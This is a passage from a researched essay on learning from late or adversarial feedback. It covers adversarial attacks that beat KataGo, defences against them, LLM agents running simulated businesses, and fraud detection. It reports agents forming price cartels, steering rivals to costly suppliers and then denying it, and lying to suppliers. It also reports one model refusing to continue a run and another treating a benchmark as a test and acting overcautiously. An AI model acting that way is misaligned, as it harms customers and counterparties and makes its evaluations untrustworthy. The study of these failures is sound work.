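Wu describes a similar failure that involved no attacker. A whole-board problem in an eighteenth-century collection depends on a huge string of stones that seems ready for capture, but the opponent would lose a larger fight by taking it. Such positions almost never come up in normal games, and an ordinary Go program misjudges this one badly. Wu trained KataGo for a week on games that all started from the problem, and it found strong moves that he hadn't seen in human analyses. The training method could evidently learn such positions, but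 normal self-play didn't provide them.

### Three defences

The problem looked fairly easy to fix, because the attack was simple enough for people to explain to novices, along with how to avoid it. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, training new attackers against each. The table gives the main results and the number of visits KataGo or its replacement used per move.

| Target | Attacker | Target's visits | Attacker's wins |
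|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | original loop attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, trained on loop positions | retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, more of this training | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | same loop attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with newer attacks added to training | attack using larger loops | 65,536 | 56% |
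| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | new loop attack | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | same new attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| New program with a transformer network | retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Wu introduced the first defence, which was to train KataGo on examples of the attack. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the attack, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. But when researchers continued training that attacker against the improved networks, it found versions of the attack that worked. The 27% result reported in *Adversarial policies in Go* shows that extra search reduced the damage from one of these attackers. Another attacker, which used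 bigger loops, then won more than half its games at the same high number of visits. At the speed reported for the 2026 match, 65,536 visits would take about 50 seconds a move, if a "variation" is the same as a visit.

Tseng and colleagues found another attack that had nothing to do with loops. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then has to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks the moves the rule forbids. The attack worked much less well when KataGo searched more deeply, but it shows that training against a known weakness can leave an unrelated one in place.

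For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve its general skill. KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of its games against each attacker at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones.

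The attacker from the final round still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. That result shows a serious flaw, because these attackers otherwise play so badly that they should almost never beat a superhuman program. But a win rate below 50% doesn't prove that the program's exploitability is above zero, since an equilibrium opponent would win half its games on average.

This experiment also shows that a failed search for weaknesses can be misleading. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that had played no part in the nine rounds. It did well against KataGo at 512 visits but stalled at 4,096, winning only 4% of its games after the equivalent of about 1,400 days of computing on one graphics processor. Another new attacker also failed when KataGo used a lot of search. If those had been the only tests, the defended KataGo would have seemed fairly safe at 4,096 visits, yet the attacker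 that won 42% of its games did so when KataGo used 16 times that many.

Similarly, within the nine rounds, three of the attackers did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat, which made those versions look more robust than the rest. The final attacker later beat those versions too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier attackers had got stuck, and that those versions were no harder to beat than the others.

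The third defence tested whether the weakness came from the type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all seemed to use *convolutional* networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of deciding whether a group is safe, which then fails on large loops. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

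The new program had the same weakness. A retrained attacker won 78% of games against it. Even the original attacker, which loses to amateurs and had never played the new program, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits.

Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore the positions that would correct its mistakes. They reached this view by ruling out one alternative, and didn't test it by training the same network another way. The fault might also lie in how neural networks generalise from examples. They cite separate work in which a network combining convolution with a transformer was more robust against some loop positions but still vulnerable.

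### KataGo since 2024

In the Go Magic interview, which the interviewer places a year or two after the research, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He says that adding more examples by hand "mostly works okay". But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of loop size, eyes inside the loop, room left for each group, and number of groups fighting at once. A network can learn most of these combinations and still fail on one that an attacker finds.

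In July 2026 KataGo's developers released its first official version to support transformer networks, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks, and announced that its main training run would switch to them. There doesn't seem to be a published test of these networks against newly trained attackers. Tseng and colleagues' result suggests that switching to a transformer won't be enough, though they didn't rule out that a much deeper one would be. The best evidence so far is that the weakness has become rarer, but nobody has shown that it's gone.

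### Are these attacks realistic?

The attackers arguably had an unrealistic advantage. They played enormous numbers of games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and they could check how it would respond to any position. The human champion Pim Niemeijer had only 20 games to find a weakness in the Stratego program Ataraxos, and a firm would have even fewer chances to probe a rival's pricing policy before market conditions changed. Keeping a system private, limiting how often others can query it and updating it regularly should make an attack harder.

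This is a good reason not to treat the 97% figure as a forecast of how KataGo would do against ordinary opponents. But finding an attack took much less computation than training its target. The gift attack took 6% as much computation as KataGo's training, and the new attack on the version from the nine rounds took less than 5%. The new attack's 1,400 processor-days would take two weeks on a hundred processors.

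The large search for an attack also has to happen only once. A human expert reproduced several of the attacks without a computer choosing the moves. The original attack also works against other Go programs, including Golaxy and FineArt, whose code isn't public. So a system's owner can't rely on secrecy if an attacker can practise on a similar system. Two firms that buy the same pricing software would each have an exact copy of the other's system to practise on.

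Another reply is that the attackers are bad at Go. In most tournaments they would be knocked out before meeting KataGo, and a weakness that only bad players exploit may seem unimportant. This is right when few opponents exploit the weakness, as the rock-paper-scissors example shows. If 10% of the paper program's opponents always play scissors and the rest resemble the original field, the program still averages 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26 points a game, and its owner might reasonably be satisfied.

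The scissors player's prospects depend on how common the paper program is. If a share p of the scissors player's games are against it, that player earns

p − 0.4(1 − p)

points a game on average, which is positive once p exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. A successful program that many people adopt therefore makes its own specialised attackers profitable. An opponent who can recognise the program doesn't even need to wait for that, because it can play scissors against the program and something sensible against everyone else. A strong Go player who learns the loop attack is in the same position. The trained attackers' general weakness came from how they trained, since they earned nothing for playing well against anyone else.

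Training for equilibrium might fix these weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suggest that with population methods such as PSRO, or the algorithm behind DeepNash, a system might encounter attacks like these during training and learn to stop them. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it in Go. Solly used DeepNash's algorithm in a much smaller game, and a trained attacker still beat it.

### Would an adaptive system be safer?

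KataGo was frozen in these tests, so it could lose to the same trick a thousand times. A person would probably change something after a few losses. The nine-round experiment gives some support for an adaptive defence, because KataGo quickly learned to beat each fixed attacker, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. A system that could update while an attacker was still searching for a weakness might stay ahead of the attacker. Tseng and colleagues list this as future work, and their results don't show whether it would work. The system would also have to recognise an attack from a few losses, whereas KataGo's defensive training used many games against a known attacker.

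Adapting to an opponent can also create new weaknesses, because a player who moves away from equilibrium to exploit someone's habits becomes exploitable in turn. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) describes a method for controlling this risk, the *restricted Nash response*. The player assumes that the opponent will follow a known fixed policy with probability p, and will otherwise be a worst-case opponent who knows about this assumption. The player then chooses the policy with the best average result.

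Against the tournament field that plays 60% rock, the best policy depends on p. If p is below 5/9, or about 56%, the player should choose at random as usual. Between 5/9 and 5/6, the player should play paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third and scissors never. This earns about 0.27 points a game against the field and risks losing 0.33 against a worst-case opponent. If p is above 5/6, or about 83%, the player should always play paper, which raises the gain to 0.4 and the risk to 1.

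Milec and colleagues start with a model of the opponent, whereas a real player has to build one from experience. In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a program to build such a model in Leduc poker. It keeps running totals of how often its opponent folds, calls and raises in different situations, and adjusts its play as the totals build up. They tested it against 12 weak opponents that it hadn't played in training and compared its winnings with those of an equilibrium policy dealt the same cards.

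The adaptive program did clearly better against seven of them, clearly worse against two, and about the same against three. Its average gain was 0.106 big blinds a hand (a big blind is a standard unit of betting in poker). Most of that came from one wildly aggressive opponent, and without it the average gain is about 0.04. The program did worst against a moderate version of a player who calls too often, a habit it should have been able to exploit. It earned 0.171 less against that player than equilibrium play would have.

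Caen and colleagues describe the program as nearly as safe as equilibrium play because it lost only 0.05 more per hand against an equilibrium opponent. That isn't a strong test of safety, because an equilibrium opponent doesn't adapt to exploit weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, even always playing paper breaks even against someone who chooses at random. None of the opponents changed its play to take advantage of the program's adjustments. One that did might fold often for a hundred hands to encourage the program to bluff, and then start calling. Training an attacker against the whole adaptive program, including the way it updates, would be a better test.

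A player can adapt more safely by tracking how much it has gained from the opponent's mistakes and never risking more than that, according to a result for repeated games cited by Milec and colleagues. If the opponent was only pretending to be weak, the player gives back those gains but ends up no worse off than with equilibrium play. This method requires knowing what equilibrium play would have earned, which is possible in Leduc poker but not in Go. KataGo also misjudged its own position and still predicted a win after it had lost, so an adaptive version would first have to learn to discount its own evaluation.

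## How do language-model agents do at running a business against rivals?

Like the frozen KataGo, an agent built on a large language model has *weights*, the numbers inside its network, that don't change while it works. But the agent can read a record of what it has done so far, and that record can change what it does next.

An agent can learn in two ways. *Learning in training* changes the model's weights and can draw on millions of attempts. *Learning within a run* changes only the text the model reads before it acts. Suppose an agent raises a subscription price to $30 and a third of its customers cancel. It can write "customers leave at $30" in a file, read the file a month later and avoid charging that price again. But if the customers left because of a service outage, the note is wrong, and the agent may follow it for the rest of the year.

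Agents need notes because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, and a year of running a business produces far more. The *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, has to drop or shorten the rest.

An agent learning within a run also gets far less practice than the Generals.io program, which had 55 million games. Running one company for one simulated year is the equivalent of a single game, and the agent's mistakes cost money while it learns about its customers and rivals. But it starts with a lot of general knowledge from training, such as what a price war is and why companies give discounts on large orders.

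### A software company with a rival that copies

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The score is the cash it holds at the end, and the run stops early if cash falls below zero. The agent works by writing code. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large clients, and it can search a database of 19 tables. At the start of each simulated week, the harness deletes everything except the agent's instructions and one memory file that the agent can edit.

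The customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum quality they will accept, and the minimum quality rises with the price. A customer who finds no acceptable plan on a billing day cancels. The agent never sees these limits and must infer them from who subscribed, who cancelled and who complained on simulated social media.

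Most effects of an agent's decisions are delayed. Advertising costs money immediately, but a subscriber pays once every 30 days. Research projects take days or weeks, and their benefits are uncertain. A drop in quality gradually lowers customers' satisfaction, which damages the company's reputation and later reduces the number of new customers. A run contains only 16 monthly billing rounds. Each round can cover thousands of customers, so an agent can learn a lot about who cancels, but it gets few chances to see how a whole strategy turns out.

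The competitor is a set of formulas rather than another agent. From time to time it launches something that raises the quality customers expect by at least a random amount, and by more if the agent has greatly improved its product. The competitor can copy between 20% and 50% of any general improvement it hasn't already matched. If the agent is 10 points ahead and the competitor copies 35%, the lead falls to 6.5 points, and a second launch that copies 35% cuts it to about 4.2. The competitor catches up more slowly on improvements aimed at a single customer group.

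The table shows some of the results. Each model had three runs.

| Model or strategy | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.8 million | none |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
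| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |

A *rule-based baseline* is a simple hand-written strategy that researchers run in the same test for comparison. This one charges fixed prices, serves one customer group, does no market research and never negotiates. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to it. It had an advantage because it was the best of 24 versions and was written with knowledge of which advertising channel worked best. But it is far from the best possible strategy, which Chen and colleagues very loosely estimate could earn $2.2 billion.

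Thirteen of the 16 models lost money even in their best run. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy, including every run by GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20.

The leading models' best runs overstate their overall performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two companies went bankrupt around day 190, so its average is about $3.8 million if a bankrupt company counts as zero. All three runs used the same random seed, so the failed runs were not set up with a harsher market. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through a run, but the only run it completed ended with $33,000. Claude Fable 5's earnings may not be entirely its own. Chen and colleagues noted on their June 2026 project page that one Fable 5 run stopped because the model refused to continue, and that some requests in the other two went to Opus 4.8 instead.

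The scoring rule also affected strategy. Only cash on the last day counts, and two of the three most profitable runs had no customers left by then. GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers quickly and had let them all go by day 420. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base and lost all of it midway through the run. Fable 5 held a smaller customer base into the final week and kept revising its plans until late in the run.

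The strongest models learned about their own customers. In its best run, Opus 4.8 sorted subscribers by how likely they were to renew. In one week's renewals, about 660 of 680 loyal customers on one plan stayed, while all of the roughly 10,600 customers in the least loyal category on another plan cancelled. Opus 4.8 used those rates to forecast the following week's income. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also spent a larger share of their advertising money on the best channel than they would have by guessing at random, and their early cash forecasts were more accurate than those of three of the models that always went bankrupt.

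How well the models coped with the competitor also seems to have mattered. Fable 5 aimed 88% of its development spending at particular customer groups, where copying is slower, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8, 25% for Qwen 3.7 Max and 11% for Grok 4.20. The rule-based baseline aimed about 97% of its spending this way. These figures fit the idea that the better strategies gave the competitor little to copy, but they come from only a few runs, and the better models differed in many other ways.

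### Taking away the rival, then most of the time

Chen and colleagues also changed one feature of the test at a time. They first varied the competitor while keeping the 500 days, the hidden preferences and the late effects. They weakened its copying, then stopped the copying but kept its scheduled launches, and finally removed the competitor. The task generally got easier as the competitor got weaker, and much easier without it.

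Removing the competitor isolates the effect of competitive pressure and shows that late feedback and hidden preferences alone don't explain the poor results. However, the only model tested this way was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose best normal run ended with $38,000. Without a competitor, the agent also no longer has to notice and answer a rival's moves, or keep paying for a better product just to hold on to its customers. Even a perfect manager would earn more in that market. Running the rule-based baseline there would help separate the two effects, because the baseline never responds to rivals.

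In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues shortened the run to 50 days, a tenth of the earlier length, and told the models to maximise cash over that period. No model finished with more cash than it started with. The models should have done much better in the shorter run if they had failed mainly because they lost track of their plans over hundreds of days. Chen and colleagues conclude that most models are also weak at coordinating decisions toward a short-term goal.

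That may be right, but 50 days may also be too short for anyone to make a profit. A company that starts with no customers can bill each new subscriber only once or twice by day 50. Even Fable 5's best run was down to about $626,000 on day 30, long before it reached $12.6 million. Shortening the run isolates the effect of its length, but it also cuts off the returns on early spending. If a fixed strategy made money in 50 days, that would be much better evidence that the models were at fault.

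### An online shop with late refunds

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market without strategic rivals, so it tests how agents handle late feedback more than how they handle competition. The agent runs an online shop for 365 simulated days and can act twice a day. It chooses what to sell from 98,843 real products listed on 1688, a Chinese wholesale site. The simulated demand for each product follows a year of real sales data.

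The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop immediately buys it from a supplier but gets the customer's money only some time after delivery. The agent starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, so 100 orders for goods that cost 20 yuan each would use up all the cash until the first payments came in. Refunds and bad reviews also arrive later, and they lower the shop's rating, so one bad product can reduce demand for everything the shop sells.

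The researchers ran eight models under two harnesses, three times per combination, for 48 runs. They also had three people with no e-commerce experience run the shop, and wrote a rule-based strategy that refilled empty listings from the daily market report.

| Operator | Average final assets (yuan) | Average orders |
|---|---|---|
| People | 217,610 | 9,442 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, better harness | 59,460 | 1,929 |
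| GPT-5.6 Sol, better harness | 52,930 | 3,251 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simpler harness | 40,890 | 996 |
| Rule-based strategy | 24,480 | 1,605 |

The best combination of model and harness ended with 27.3% as much money as the people averaged, though that was still about 20 times what it started with. Ten of the 16 combinations beat the rule-based strategy, which no model did in CEO-Bench. The people earned less per order than Qwen3.7-Max but sold almost five times as much. As their cash grew, they tried more expensive products, then returned to cheaper, faster-selling ones when the expensive ones disappointed. They also followed the seasons more closely. There were only three people, but they were beginners, so years of professional practice don't explain their lead.

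Shi and colleagues describe two ways in which agents got worse as the year went on. The first is that some acted much less often. With the simpler harness, Qwen3.7-Max used its tools in 68% of decision periods in one quarter, but this later fell to 23%, and much of its remaining activity was checking on suppliers. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop couldn't recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods, although it could still have listed new products.

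Others stayed active but kept to a policy that wasn't working. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. In this simulator, each product's demand is independent, so removing one only loses its sales. The agent kept removing products, going from 47 on day 54 to three on day 322. This resembles Hogarth's typhoid physician, because the agent's own policy was causing the decline in sales. It could have tested its theory by putting a few products back and checking whether sales of the others fell.

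Qwen3.7-Max made a simpler mistake with a similar effect. On day 282 of one run, it misremembered the simulation as ending on day 285 and stopped filling empty listings, although 83 days remained. It found the error only after day 285 had passed.

Acting often is not enough for an agent to match people's results. With the simpler harness, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with less than a fifth of the people's money, even though it acted in at least 99% of its decision periods every month and made 7,257 tool calls, compared with their 8,311.

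### Does an agent bargain better with practice?

A final balance reflects both what a model knew at the start and what it learned along the way. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines learning more directly. Its agents start with 100,000 yuan and run up to four online shops for a year. They haggle with suppliers over stock, and about a quarter of the suppliers turn out to be dishonest. Fixed rules decide what each supplier will accept, and a language model only words the replies, so an agent can't get a better price just by writing persuasively.

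The harness deletes the oldest exchanges whenever the agent's record reaches 120,000 *tokens* (word fragments). The agent is told this rule in advance and can keep up to 20 notes that survive the deletion. A sensible strategy would be to write down the lowest price each supplier had accepted and start from that price next time.

Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each and compared 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. For 16 of the models, they found no clear sign that the agent pushed the price down as the year went on. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview improved the most. The team that develops Qwen made the benchmark, but its suppliers follow fixed rules, which leaves little room for judgement in this measure.

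Bargaining gives quick and clear feedback, because the agent learns within the same negotiation whether the supplier has accepted. Most of the models still didn't clearly improve, so delayed feedback can't be the whole problem. However, an agent that got a good price the first time had little room to do better, and 8,647 purchases come to only about 480 per model, which might be too few to show a small improvement.

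Agents could make a lot of money without improving at this. GPT-5.6 Sol turned its 100,000 yuan into an average of 1,431,425, the most of any model, but it ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at bargaining and avoiding fraud, but ranked near the middle on profit. Four models went bankrupt in some runs.

### Vending machines in the same place

The competitor in CEO-Bench follows a formula, MerchantBench has no rival shops, and in E-Commerce Bench the agent bargains with suppliers that follow fixed rules. Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, is designed to make agents compete directly with each other.

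The Arena builds on a solo test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, bargains with them by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end. In the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another and trade, but each has its own score.

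A price agreement between such agents is profitable but unstable. Suppose two agents each sell 60 cans a day at an agreed profit of $1 a can. If one cuts its price by 20 cents, it might sell 100 cans and earn $80, while the other sells 20 and earns $20. If the second agent then matches the cut, each sells 60 cans again and earns $48. The agent that cut first gains $20 on the first day but loses $12 each day after its rival responds, so two days at the matched price wipe out the gain. Breaking the agreement pays only if the rival is slow to react or the year is about to end.

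Agents have both made and broken agreements on prices. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

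Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. So an agent's knowledge of earlier models may be a poor guide to how a newer rival from the same family will behave.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol won three of four Arena games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The table compares the three models' average balances in the Arena games with their averages in the solo test.

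| Model | Solo | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The three agents' combined earnings were about 22% lower in the Arena than when each ran its machine alone. GPT-6 Sol's earnings fell the most in dollars, but it still finished well ahead of the other two. This is evidence that a model that runs a machine well alone can also do well with rivals nearby, though it comes from only four games among three models. The results don't show whether GPT-6 Sol anticipated its rivals' moves or just bought more cheaply and stocked better.

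Profit in the Arena is also an unusual measure of strategic skill, because the game isn't zero-sum. Members of a cartel can all make more money at their customers' expense, without outplaying anyone. This kind of price-fixing is illegal in most countries.

All three models also lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 had paid $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. Lying helped in that case, but a language model plays the suppliers. Real suppliers might check the claim or stop dealing with a customer who lied.

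### Is the gap closing?

There don't seem to be published results for the newest models (GPT-6, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2) on CEO-Bench, MerchantBench or E-Commerce Bench, but there are some on Vending-Bench 2. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November on Andon Labs' results, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The table combines these figures with Andon Labs' earlier ones, Futurism's for Gemini 3 Pro and Chen and colleagues' for Fable 5.

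| Model family | Average final balance, from a start of $500 |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 Pro, just under $5,500; 4 Carbon, $16,484 |
| GPT | 5.5, $7,524; 5.6 Sol, $9,619; 6 Astra, $15,515; 6 Sol, $14,428 |
| Grok | 4.3, $35; 4.5, $3,887; 4.6, $9,047; 4.7, $10,537 |
| Claude Opus | 4.6, $8,018; 4.7, $10,937; 5, $11,182; 5.5, $9,235 |
| Claude Fable | 5, about $5,700; 5.1, $5,422; 5.2, $9,628 |

Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the record scores up to September 2026 and found that they rose by $822 a month. The best score has about doubled since Opus 4.6 led with $8,018 in February. On CEO-Bench, results jumped even more sharply from one model version to the next. The best run went from $33,000 with GPT-5.5 to $11.3 million with GPT-5.6 Sol, and from $71,000 with Opus 4.7 to $2.4 million with Opus 4.8. Fable 5's best run reached 80% of the rule-based baseline, so a newer model could well have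 passed that baseline by now.

These results are good evidence that language-model agents can run a business when feedback is late, but they don't show steady progress with each release. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, although the drop could be chance, since Andon Labs gives Opus 5's average a margin of error of about $2,100. Fable 5.2 came only 12th. According to 新智元, it suspected that it was in a test and recalled details of the simulator from a published paper. It treated a supplier's collapse as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question, placed orders too small for bulk discounts, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs says this caution explains only part of the low score.

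The tests also rank the models differently. Fable 5 had the best run in CEO-Bench but did poorly at running a vending machine. Opus 4.7 earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol from a vending machine, but in CEO-Bench it lost 93% of its money in its best run, while GPT-5.6 Sol made millions. A rising score on one test is therefore weak evidence of improvement on the others.

Even in vending, agents could still earn much more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the benchmark, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year. Gemini 4 Carbon earned 26% of that. The best agent in MerchantBench managed a similar 27% of the human result, but that result came from people who actually ran the shop. If the record keeps rising by $822 a month, it will take nearly five more years to reach $63,000, though progress may not be that steady.

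The case for a lasting weakness is stronger if the weakness is in learning within a run. A model that starts out knowing that suppliers discount large orders will earn more than one that doesn't, even if neither learns anything during the year. Better training could therefore explain much of the rise in scores. The evidence from within runs is less encouraging. Most agents in E-Commerce Bench didn't clearly improve at bargaining, and some in MerchantBench held on to false beliefs for months. The bargaining results show that this weakness appears even when feedback isn't late. Besides getting feedback in time, an agent has to draw the right conclusion from what happened, keep it in its notes and drop it when later results contradict it.

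Opus 4.8's analysis of its subscribers shows that models can do some of this, and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview got better prices with practice. But these models all predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4. Newer models clearly earn more from a vending machine, but we don't know whether they also learn more from running one for a year. Using the newest models to repeat Fan and colleagues' comparison of repeat purchases would test this directly.

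## What happens where no good simulator exists?

A researcher can restart a simulated shop, remove its rival or look up what its customers wanted. Banks and investors can't do any of this, so they have to learn from records of real events, which arrive late, leave a lot out and depend on their own earlier decisions.

Card fraud detection, share trading and forecasting world events are useful to compare because they make learning difficult in different ways. Fraud detectors get late and partial feedback while criminals try to evade them. Traders find out quickly whether they made money, but competition from other traders erodes the profit from any strategy that works. Forecasters may wait months for an answer, but usually nobody is trying to make their forecasts fail.

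### Card fraud

Banks and payment companies have long used machine learning against fraud. A detector has about a tenth of a second to score a payment's risk. The company blocks the riskiest payments, and its investigators contact some cardholders about other suspicious ones.

Reliable answers about whether a payment was fraudulent take much longer. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports that investigators in one payment system blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. If a customer has to dispute the payment, the answer can take 30 to 180 days, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).

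Investigators' answers arrive before other labels, but they cover only a few payments, all of which the detector already suspected. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) tested how best to use these answers, using data from more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived after a fixed delay. The table shows the average number of fraudulent cards among the 100 checked each day, over ten months of payments from 2014 and 2015, with a 15-day delay.

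| What the detector learned from | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked |
|---|---|
| Investigators' labels and delayed labels, in two separate models | 38 |
| Investigators' labels only | 36 |
| Every label, with no delay (impossible in practice) | 31 |
| Investigators' labels and delayed labels, pooled in one model | 25 |
| Delayed labels only | 24 |
| Delayed labels, with no updates after the start | 23 |

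With immediate labels, daily retraining would have found eight more fraudulent cards per hundred than never updating the model. The 15-day delay reduced that gain to one. In a smaller set of payments from 2013, the delay reduced the gain from seven to four.

The investigators' labels more than made up for the delay, even though they were a biased sample. A detector that has to pick the 100 most suspicious cards benefits from training on suspicious cards. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues pooled these labels with the delayed ones, the investigators' labels had little influence because the delayed labels were far more numerous. They also tried a standard correction for biased samples, which gives less weight to the cases most likely to have been selected. The corrected detector performed worse, probably because those cases were also the most likely to be fraudulent, although it also used a different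 learning program.

Retraining slows a fraud detector's decline without necessarily stopping it. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of alerts that are right with the share of frauds caught. The score of a detector that was never updated fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. Retrained versions scored 6% to 10% higher but also declined. Fraud became rarer over those periods, which by itself tends to lower F1. *SHERLOCK* (2025) describes an online-shopping system that starts retraining whenever its weekly average performance drops by 5%. After one such drop, performance took about seven days to recover.

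Another way to cope is to check a payment again later. Thieves often use a stolen card several times in quick succession, and more than 90% of the defrauded cards that Nguyen and colleagues studied had another payment within a day of the first fraud. Their detector used the payments before and after a suspicious one, and it did better than a similar detector that used only the earlier ones. This can't stop the first theft, but it can help investigators block the card sooner and prevent later ones.

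### The payments nobody can check

However long the company waits, it never finds out how a blocked payment would have turned out. A detector that wrongly flags some group of customers can therefore keep blocking their payments without producing any evidence of its mistake, much like Hogarth's personnel manager, who never hired low scorers.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a fraud detector using blocked payments at eBay. Their training data included 3.91 million blocked payments and 2.06 million approved payments whose outcomes were known. A language model wrote the code that calculated the detector's reward. For approved payments, the reward depended on whether fraud had occurred. For blocked payments, it relied mainly on a newer detector's risk score, which served as a better-informed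 guess at the missing outcome.

They trained on payments from February 2026, used March's payments to choose the best version, and tested it on payments from April to July. They set each detector to catch 80% of fraud by value. At that setting, 47% of the money the existing system blocked was fraudulent, compared with 50% for a version trained only on approved payments and 55% for the version that also learned from blocked ones.

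These gains are useful but small compared with the changes from month to month. At the same setting, the existing system's precision was 61% in April and 19% in May. The new detector's lead over it in individual months ranged from −0.6 to 3.5 points, below its eight-point lead over the four months combined. The test could use only payments with known outcomes, so it can't show directly whether the guesses about blocked payments were right. And because Qu and colleagues took their labels on September 1, customers had only about a month to dispute payments from late July.

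A company could learn which blocked payments are really fraudulent by approving a small random sample of those it would normally block. If it blocks 1,000 payments a day, averaging $100 each, and half are fraudulent, letting ten through costs about $500 a day in fraud. The sample gives an unbiased check on the detector, though ten cases a day won't reveal a rare mistake quickly.

### An attack that arrives before its labels

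Tan, Ma and Zhang's *SR-Fraud* (2026) tested fraud detection on nine weeks of payments at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, where labels became available only after about two weeks. The sample had 16,140 payments and 813 frauds. A quarter of the frauds came from one coordinated attack in week eight, which was too recent for even the regularly retrained detector to have learned from it.

The retrained detector still caught 9 percentage points more of the attack than one that was never updated. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model that could read each customer's recent payments, caught 38 points more than the never-updated detector. It had seen no labelled examples of the attack, but its general knowledge and the customer's history apparently made up for the missing feedback.

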